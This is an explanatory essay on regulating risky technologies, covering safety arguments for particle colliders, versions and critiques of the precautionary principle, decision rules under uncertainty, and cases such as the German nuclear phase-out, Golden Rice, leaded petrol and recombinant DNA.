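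Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left one reaction out of their model. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

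Particle colliders are the best-known test of the argument. Before one opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars we can see. A key analysis in the safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

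The argument had a gap, because the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If planets were often destroyed, only people on the surviving ones would be around to consider the question. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had already run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the danger was, if anything, smaller than the report had stated, despite the flaw in its argument.

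The worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published odds for this, but one of them spoke of a probability below 10^−40. No one can be that sure that the argument for the collider's safety is sound. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the collider, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought nobody had yet given good reasons for so low a figure.

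That last figure is also the weak point in their argument. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a million, the earlier total would be two in a billion instead of one in a million. There are reasons to expect a low figure for colliders. The strange-matter disaster, for example, requires that strange matter be more stable than ordinary matter, that colliders produce negatively charged clumps of it, and that the clumps react readily enough to grow. A mistake in one step of the safety argument wouldn't make all three true. Officials can fairly rely on such reasons, but must state them separately, because the report's figure of one in a billion doesn't include them.

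A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions reduces the risk of error far more than a more precise version of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 study of black holes at the Geneva collider combined three arguments. The first was that any black hole would evaporate. The second was that a black hole that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether it was dangerous. The third was that a black hole that neither evaporated nor kept a charge would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments aren't fully independent, since all of them rely on current physics. If a shared assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, adding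 more arguments that depend on it can't bring the chance of error below that.

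## The precautionary principle, its critics and its narrower versions

The safety arguments for particle colliders draw on decades of established physics. A new chemical or organism may have no safety argument of that quality, and the probability that it will cause serious harm may be unknown. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases and supports protective measures before science has established harm. Its versions differ on how serious the danger must be, how strong the evidence must be and what action should follow.

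The precautionary principle entered law in West Germany. *Vorsorge* means foresight or taking care in advance. In the 1970s the government adopted a *Vorsorgeprinzip* to limit pollution before scientists had proved what it damaged. In 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas defended a "heuristic of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains this as giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics replied that people who systematically discount good news will form false beliefs. A regulator can avoid that by judging the evidence impartially and then asking for more of it before approving a dangerous product.

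In 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version. Their statement calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't require the precautions to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

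In a 2000 communication, the European Commission took a middle position. It wanted precautions to be proportionate, open to revision, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It left the burden of proof to be settled case by case, but noted that companies already carry it wherever the law requires approval before sale, as with drugs and pesticides. Carter and Peterson complain that another European Union description of the principle, "enabling rapid response in the face of a possible danger", is too vague to serve as a decision rule.

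### Four parts of the wording

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, divides any version into a harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution. For an approval gate, it also matters who has to prove what. Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Some scientific evidence, short of proof | A possibility that nobody has ruled out |
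| Response | Officials may take cost-effective measures | Officials must ban the product |
| Proof | The regulator has to show a danger | The developer has to show safety |

Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, and one laboratory study suggests it could kill some fish in nearby streams. The fish populations would recover within two years. Under the weaker wording in every row, the principle gives officials no reason to act, because the damage is neither serious nor irreversible.

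If the principle covers any harm, officials may take a cheap precaution, such as making farmers spray further from the water. If the response also has to be a ban, they must keep the pesticide off the market even if the lost crops are worth far more than the fish. With the stronger wording on evidence, they must do so even without the laboratory study, as long as someone can describe how fish might die. And if the company has to prove safety, the ban lasts until it does, or forever if only certainty counts as proof.

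Most people who want to shift the burden of proof to developers don't demand certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misreading to think they do, since a developer could instead have to meet a stated standard, as drug companies do with one or two successful trials. Who bears the burden also affects what people find out. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to look for harm, while one that must show safety has to do the research.

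Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, adds a statistical reason for precaution. Scientists usually assume that a substance has no effect unless there is strong evidence that it does. That is sensible in a journal, but a regulator who does the same treats "no proof of harm" as safety. Suppose a chemical has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a small study would detect a real harm only 20% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the study finds no harm, the chance that the chemical is harmful falls only to 46%.

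### If every option is dangerous

Steel describes a common criticism as a dilemma in which weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) thinks it hard to see the Rio wording as more than a truism, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before allowing cost-effective measures against serious damage. But even an obvious rule can be worth writing down if people keep breaking it, and governments have often waited for proof. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

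Criticism of strong versions comes mainly from Sunstein. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes a strong principle that requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates possible risks too, so this principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Steel discusses the example of surgeons who give patients antibiotics to prevent infection. The antibiotics may save a patient, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, so a surgeon who followed the strong principle would have to both give and withhold them.

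Defenders of the precautionary principle have several replies to the objection that precautions carry dangers of their own. One is to ignore dangers below some minimum level of evidence, but this doesn't help a surgeon deciding whether to give antibiotics to prevent infection, because antibiotic resistance is as well documented as infection. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only by the danger that prompted it, so the surgeon would consider only infection. Steel answers that nobody has a good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. A third reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But banning a product is also an action, so a government whose ban injures people has harmed them.

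A better reply to Sunstein is that few people defend the rule he attacks. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. But to find out which danger is greater, officials must compare the size and likelihood of harm from acting and from not acting, which is much of what a cost-benefit analysis involves.

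Steel also argues from history that long delays in responding to early warnings have often led to serious and lasting harm, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved mild rules or none at all. In one such case, the rule was only a warning label on American products that contained the sweetener saccharin. This record is good evidence that governments have often acted too late on pollution and toxic substances, but it is weaker evidence about approval gates, because false refusals are hard to see.

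### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that even a mild precautionary principle conflicts with basic conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out and rejects this argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* Peterson's principle applies when two options could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe. If neither chance is negligible and one is sufficiently higher than the other, an official should prefer the option with the lower chance.

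Peterson proves that no one can satisfy this principle and three other conditions at once. The first is that officials can rank all their options in a consistent order. The second is that they never prefer an option if another does at least as well whatever happens. The third is that a lower chance of catastrophe can exactly make up for worse prospects if no catastrophe occurs.

Most of the conflict comes from the trade-offs. Suppose one design for a chemical plant has a 1% chance of disaster and modest prospects otherwise. Another has a 2% chance of the same disaster but better prospects otherwise. If one percentage point counts as a sufficient difference, officials who follow the mild principle must prefer the first design, however good the second one's prospects are. But if they also accept trade-offs, the two designs are equally good when the second one's prospects are better by some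 amount, and officials would then have to prefer the first design while being indifferent between the two.

Boyer-Kassem makes three objections:

- Peterson assumes that officials can list every possible outcome. Precaution may matter most when they can't, as when nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer.
- The trade-off condition assumes that enough ordinary benefit can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe, which strict defenders of the principle deny.
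- Peterson's principle compares only the *most likely* catastrophe from each option. Suppose one way of repairing a leaking reactor has a single 10% chance of killing the repair team, while another could kill them in five different ways, each with a 4% chance. The principle favours the second method, although its total risk is 20%.

The flaw raised in the third objection is in Peterson's wording and can be repaired. Peterson defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart later proved a more general result in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). It doesn't require officials to compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities, and it uses the total chance of a catastrophe, so the reactor example no longer counts against it.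 The contradiction follows if, in even one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable.

Defenders therefore have to choose. They can give avoiding catastrophe strict priority, or they can let large enough benefits outweigh some extra risk, but they can't do both. Many prefer to soften the priority by ignoring small risks, and Stefánsson shows that this causes trouble of its own. Suppose officials ignore any difference in risk below one percentage point and choose between these options by their benefits:

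| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 10 |
| B | 1.6% | 20 |
| C | 2.2% | 30 |

They prefer B to A and C to B, because the risk differs by only 0.6 points in each pair. But they prefer A to C, where the difference is 1.2 points, so whichever option they choose, there is another they prefer.

Ignoring any risk below a fixed level avoids the circularity but makes approval depend on how officials group their decisions. Suppose they ignore risks below 1%, and ten chemicals each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each chemical would pass if reviewed separately, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.9%, so the ten could be refused if reviewed together. To be consistent, officials would have to review every product they will ever consider in a single assessment, which is impossible.

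### Safety through trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made a different argument against the principle in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is safe largely by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial wants what Wildavsky called "trial without error", and so prevents people from discovering safer methods through experience. New technologies also make societies richer and more skilled, which helps them recover from dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky therefore thought that the less people know about future dangers, the less sense it makes to spend heavily on preventing particular ones.

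The history of chlorofluorocarbons partly supports the case for trial and error. These chemicals replaced poisonous refrigerants around 1930, when no regulator had reason to suspect a danger to the ozone layer. A strict approval rule might have kept the poisonous refrigerants in use. But more than forty years passed before chemists recognised the danger, and by then chlorofluorocarbons were in products all over the world. Trial and error works well if mistakes are small, quickly visible and correctable, but it fails if a mistake makes further trials impossible.

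Quiggin draws the opposite conclusion from ignorance. Any calculation about a new technology leaves things out, and he thinks the omissions usually make the result too optimistic, especially for poorly understood technologies. As evidence, he cites large investment projects, whose planners have often overestimated the returns. Suppose past estimates were on average 1 too high for familiar technologies and 4 too high for unfamiliar ones. A familiar technology with an estimated value of 5 is then worth 4, and an unfamiliar one with an estimated value of 6 is worth only 2.

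Calculations can leave out harms, which is a good argument for a margin of error but not for refusing whatever is unfamiliar. They can also leave out benefits, such as thalidomide's later use against cancer, so estimates of the losses from refusal may be too low as well.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Officials who have no probabilities can't calculate an expected value, so decision theorists have proposed two simple rules that don't need them. Under *maximin*, an official picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, the official works out the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest.

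Suppose refusal gives 0, while approval gives 100 if the technology is good and either −50 or −1,000 if it is bad:

| Decision | If good | If bad | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Approve, possible loss of 50 | 100 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Approve, possible loss of 1,000 | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

With a possible loss of 50, an official who follows maximin refuses, since the 0 from refusing is better than −50. One who follows minimax regret approves, since refusing a good technology means a regret of 100 and approving a bad one means a regret of only 50. With a possible loss of 1,000, both refuse.

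In a choice like this, maximin leads to refusal whenever approval could cause any loss, however large the possible gain. The economist John Harsanyi mocked the rule with the case of someone who stays in a terrible job in New York instead of flying to a wonderful one in Chicago, because the plane might crash. Minimax regret is less extreme and favours approval whenever the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. The ordinary threshold formula gives the same result if there is a 50% chance of harm.

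Both rules can lead to bad decisions when some information about probabilities is available. If the chance of losing 1,000 is only 1%, approval has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, but both rules lead to refusal. Minimax regret leads to approval when there is a 90% chance of losing 50, even though approval then has an expected value of −35.

It isn't clear whether maximin or minimax regret is the more cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail to save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm to animals that drink the treated water counts as −5. Maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are −17 with treatment and −12 without it, and so favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax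 regret compares the largest regrets, which are 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, and so favours treatment. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, but many environmentalists would say treating it is.

### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule. Building on work by John Rawls, he limits it to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable; the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the other options could have unacceptable results; and those results are realistic, not just imaginable. Hopster reports that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on the last condition.

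A new food colouring that might cause birth defects would plausibly meet all four conditions, if nobody could estimate the risk. Rejecting it would only leave some food a duller orange. A drug for a fatal disease would fail the second condition, because patients care a great deal about what they would lose if it were rejected.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If the possible gain is tiny and the possible loss is terrible, minimax regret and most other rules also favour refusal, so the case gives no reason to prefer maximin when the gain is larger. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule can capture precaution. Gardiner's rule is still a useful test. An official who wants to refuse a technology because of its worst case should first check whether anyone would miss its benefits, as somebody usually would if the technology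 is important.

Justice to later generations is a moral reason to look at the worst case even when the benefits matter. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares wasting money on climate precautions that prove unnecessary with doing too little and having a release of methane make the Earth barely habitable. McKinnon argues that the second mistake would be so unjust to later generations that people should guard against it without knowing its probability. The argument holds because a precaution that only wastes money can't ruin the people it was meant to protect. It doesn't establish which choice is fair to later generations when a technology could also save them from disaster.

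### Proportionality

In his own version of the principle, Steel answers the charge of paralysis with two requirements, which he groups under "proportionality". The first, consistency, rules out using a version of the principle to justify a precaution if the same version also counts against that precaution. The second, efficiency, requires officials to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

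In practice, officials first decide what harm they want to prevent, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose they start with the rule "ban anything that might cause a catastrophe" and apply it to a pesticide that may be wiping out bees. A ban might lead to famine, so the rule also forbids the ban. They raise the standard to "ban anything for which scientists know a plausible route to catastrophe". If scientists know such a route from the pesticide but not from the ban, the new rule supports the ban without also forbidding it. If a limit on spraying would protect the bees equally well, the limit is the more efficient choice.

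Steel says that if no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nobody could use the principle to justify it. The consistency test is also useful because it makes regulators judge their own measures by the standard they apply to others. But its answer depends heavily on which danger has better evidence. If scientists know an equally plausible route to disaster on both sides, raising the standard of evidence will exclude both dangers from consideration or neither, and officials will need another way to decide.

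### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches give strict priority to avoiding catastrophe. Stefánsson (2024) explains their rule in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. The rule gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second measures ordinary benefits and costs. Officials choose the option with the best expected first score, meaning the lowest chance of catastrophe, and use the second score only to break ties. The scores are called "lexical utilities" because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

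This rule avoids paralysis when both options are dangerous. A lexical official would approve the earlier technology that halved a society's risk of extinction but carried a small risk of its own, because it made the society more likely to survive the century. The official would refuse a technology that made survival very slightly less likely, even if it ended poverty and cured cancer.

It is hard to accept that any chance of a public health catastrophe, however small, outweighs all other welfare, and Stefánsson doesn't believe it. Officials can't fix the problem by ignoring tiny differences, because that brings back the circular ranking of options A, B and C.

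The line between a catastrophe and an ordinary loss causes another difficulty. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. It counts a certain number of intensive care patients as a catastrophe, and its trusted experts all expect at most one fewer than that number. The economic gain seems to justify staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient than the others do, which would be a catastrophe. Because this expert might be right, no economic gain can now justify staying open. Making the line vague doesn't help, because it leads either to circular preferences or to cases in which the government may neither lock down nor stay open.

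Stefánsson allows that the rule may still work well in practice when probabilities are too vague for a standard calculation. The rule is most plausible for extinction, where just surviving and not surviving may differ in kind. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Steel and Bartha, extends the rule to several catastrophes at once. If the catastrophes are equally bad and can all happen, officials should minimize the expected number of catastrophes. With money for only one project, they would cut one risk from 5% to 3% rather than another from 2% to 1%.

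### Separate rules for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong principle, also proposed two narrower ones. Under his rule for irreversible harm, officials should pay extra to keep their options open while they learn, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. The amount depends on how valuable those options are, so the rule doesn't forbid every permanent step.

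Under Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm, officials should take very bad outcomes seriously even when they are unlikely, and should pay for a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If a technology has a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 10. A government following this rule might spend 15 to remove the danger, but not 5,000. Sunstein would have officials decide by the worst case only in special conditions, such as when they can't assign probabilities and can avoid the worst case at little cost.

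Under separate rules, a small but permanent loss calls for flexibility while people are still learning, and a huge loss calls for a margin of safety even if people could eventually recover. Neither rule gives an exact answer, because somebody has to decide how large the margin should be.

Stewart discusses a way to set the margin when officials have a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. They keep only the options that are best under at least one probability in the range, then choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose approval brings 100 if the technology is good and −1,000 if it is bad, and experts put the chance that it is bad at between 1% and 20%. The expected value of approval then ranges from 89 down to −120, so officials should refuse. If the experts narrow the range to between 1% and 5%, the lowest value is 45, and officials should approve.

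With this approach, when the choice is between approving and refusing, and refusal is worth zero, officials approve if the highest plausible probability of harm is below the ordinary approval threshold, which here is 100/1,100, or about 9%. New evidence can then lead to approval by ruling out the worst estimates, even if the best guess stays the same. But one alarming estimate can block approval, so officials have to decide whose estimates count as plausible, and companies and campaigners will both have reasons to dispute the range.

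## What strict and loose gates did in nuclear power, crops, chemicals and biology

Past approvals and refusals help check disputed estimates of risk, although people seldom see what was lost when a technology was refused. Nuclear power is an exception. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan and Germany shut reactors that had run for decades, so economists could compare the years before and after the shutdowns.

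### Japan and Germany shut their reactors

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident and none of it 14 months later. Utilities burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices rose a lot with regions where they rose little, to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. It estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014, and it put deaths from the evacuation around the plant at 1,232. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so if the effect was the same elsewhere, higher prices caused about 4,600 deaths nationally.

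The government also urged people to save electricity, and He and Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill*, link those campaigns to more deaths on very hot days, when people left their air conditioning off. The effects of the campaigns and the price changes are hard to separate completely, but both followed from the shortage of nuclear power. The estimate of 1,280 also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

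Air pollution is the main harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out. The government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, point out that nothing about the reactors had changed. The government closed them because an accident in Japan had changed German politics, so what followed is easier to attribute to the closures.

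But Germany was also building wind and solar plants, and fuel prices were moving, so a simple comparison of years would mislead. Jarvis and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on hourly data for demand, weather, prices and power plants. The model predicts how much each plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives the results for an average year:

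| | Output with closures (TWh) | Output without (TWh) | Deaths with closures | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | – | – |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | 3,776 | 2,871 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | 4,143 | 3,988 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | 366 | 293 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power and accounts for about 900 of the roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year. Germany also exported less electricity. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the working paper valued the harm from air pollution at $8.7 billion a year, or nearly $8 million per death, out of a total cost of about $12 billion. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the journal version.

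The model assumes the same output from wind, solar and other renewables in both cases. If closing reactors pushed Germany to build renewables faster, the true cost was lower than estimated. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of 24,000 premature deaths. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, but its figure does not necessarily contradict this one, because it covers more years and includes the reactors that closed after 2017.

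Closing the reactors also removed some risk of an accident. Suppose a major accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. At the lowest estimate of their cost, €3 billion a year, the closures would pay off only if the ten reactors together had at least a 1.5% chance of such an accident each year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors have a 0.13% chance per year, less than a tenth of the break-even level. If an accident near a large city could cost €2 trillion, the closures would come close to breaking even on the lowest estimate, but on the highest estimate their costs would still exceed their benefits.

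The closures were therefore probably a false refusal that killed people every year. Japan had a better reason to shut its reactors at first, since a tsunami had just disabled the safety systems at Fukushima and inspectors needed time to check other plants for the same weakness. That reason ceased to apply as they finished their inspections. Japan restarted the first reactor under its new safety rules in August 2015.

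### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has inserted genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimate that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life-years between 2002 and 2012 because approval of the rice was delayed. This measure includes years of poor health as well as years lost to early death. If later years are not discounted, the estimate is about 2 million.

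Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice would prevent only about 9% of the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India. Even so, they valued its benefits at $2.78 billion and the cost of introducing it at $20 million, for a net gain of $2.76 billion. They then asked how large a hidden, permanent cost the Indian government must have feared to prefer waiting. Suppose it thought there was a 50% chance that the fear was baseless, and expected to find out after ten years on average. At a discount rate of 3%, waiting was worth

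0.5 × 0.77 × $2.76 billion = $1.07 billion,

where 0.77 allows for the benefits arriving later. Approving at once was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost, so waiting was better only if that cost was above about $1.7 billion. That is 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

This reverses the quasi-option reasoning of Arrow and Fisher to infer the fear from the delay. In the model, a dollar of feared permanent cost counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost if the answer is ten years away, and $1.94 if it is one year away. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new fear just before a decision.

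The calculation assumes that farmers could have planted Golden Rice in 2002, but no version was ready for them to plant. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the claim that the rice was almost ready in 2002 "silly". In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), they point out that the International Rice Research Institute, which develops the crop, said in 2017 that it still had to breed varieties suitable for Asia. WashU's earlier article *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports that the new strains still yielded less than the rice farmers already grew.

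The best evidence of a technical problem comes from India. Bollinedi, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) bred the trait into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, and described the results in *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*. The plants produced plenty of beta-carotene but were pale and stunted, with very little grain. The inserted DNA had landed in a rice gene that helps control growth and disrupted it.

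In *Golden Rice*, their reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) say they took the 2002 date from what experienced breeders expected. They also blame regulation for part of the technical delay. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, so testing many insertions side by side would have been very expensive. The developers chose one and spent years crossing it into local varieties.

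That is a fair point, because a breeder with ten insertions to choose from could have dropped the one that stunted the plant. But 2002 is still not a realistic date, because the first version of the rice contained far less beta-carotene than later versions. If good seed would have been ready in 2010 under lighter rules, the delay up to 2012 lost about 400,000 life-years before discounting, and fewer if farmers took up the seed slowly. The feared cost of $1.7 billion would also shrink, because the lack of good seed, rather than a government's hidden fear, would explain part of the delay.

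The Philippines is a clearer case of a gate causing delay. Its agriculture department issued a permit to grow the crop commercially in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the crop there. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case. It is hard to find an unbounded loss here, because ordinary rice already makes beta-carotene in its leaves and farmers who regret planting the new variety can go back to the old one.

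### Leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. It examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers and garage workers, found no good reason for a ban, and warned that longer exposure might still do harm. Sales resumed in 1926. The industry then funded most of the research over the next forty years.

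Leaded petrol did face a gate of sorts, but with the wrong test. A study of a few months could detect acute poisoning in grown men but not slow damage to children's brains. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimate in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022) that lead exposure, mostly from petrol, lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 per person on average. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The lead additive stopped engines from knocking, but ethanol could do the same, so the relevant benefit, *B* in the threshold formula, was only lead's small advantage over ethanol.

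British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. By 1965, doctors had good but incomplete evidence that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. If the Netherlands had banned asbestos then instead of waiting until 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs, according to a Dutch estimate.

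Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would have passed almost any gate available in 1930. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 how CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Newman and colleagues, in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

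Luck kept the damage to the ozone layer much smaller than it could have been. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that chemists could have used bromine in place of chlorine. He said bromine is about a hundred times as dangerous to ozone, atom for atom. Using it could have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

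### How often are warnings wrong?

The European Environment Agency published 14 case studies in the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* in 2001 and 20 more in the second in 2013. They cover hazards such as lead, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons. In many of these cases, officials waited decades to act on a sound warning.

The volumes mostly cover hazards whose harm was already well known when they were chosen, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. Even if only 50 of 1,000 serious warnings about new products had proved correct, a collection of 34 famous disasters would still include an early warning in nearly every case. The volumes are good evidence of what officials do with a correct warning, such as asking for more proof while exposure continues, but they don't show how many false warnings officials would have to act on to catch the correct ones.

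Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to answer this in the second volume. They examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and judged that only four actually were. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists still disagreed about it, and in some, the authorities had never introduced any regulation.

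This is a useful correction to critics who count every disputed rule as a mistake. But four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases came from complaints, and nobody complains about a product that a company quietly dropped. Hansen and Tickner also judged cases by whether the danger was real, whereas a refusal is false if blocking the technology did more harm than good. Reactor accidents are a real danger, so Germany's closures would not count as a false alarm by their test, even if coal smoke killed many more people than the reactors would have.

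### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried about their own experiments because the bacterium they used, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might spread from person to person. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. These included adding genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

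About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with a graded gate, which required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Laboratories had to use sealed cabinets or filtered air for some work, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

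The guidelines then loosened as evidence came in. Specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, had lost so many of the traits an epidemic germ needs that an accidentally inserted gene would not turn it into one. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes exempted many experiments from the rules in 1979 and relaxed most of the remaining rules over the next few years. By 1982, American patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

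The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition and commercial pressure drove much of the loosening, and that scientists generalised too freely from evidence about one feeble strain. Asilomar also set aside biological weapons, and most of its participants wanted the research to continue. These are reasons to doubt the process, but the decision looks right for ordinary laboratory work, which thousands of laboratories have since done without causing the epidemic people feared.

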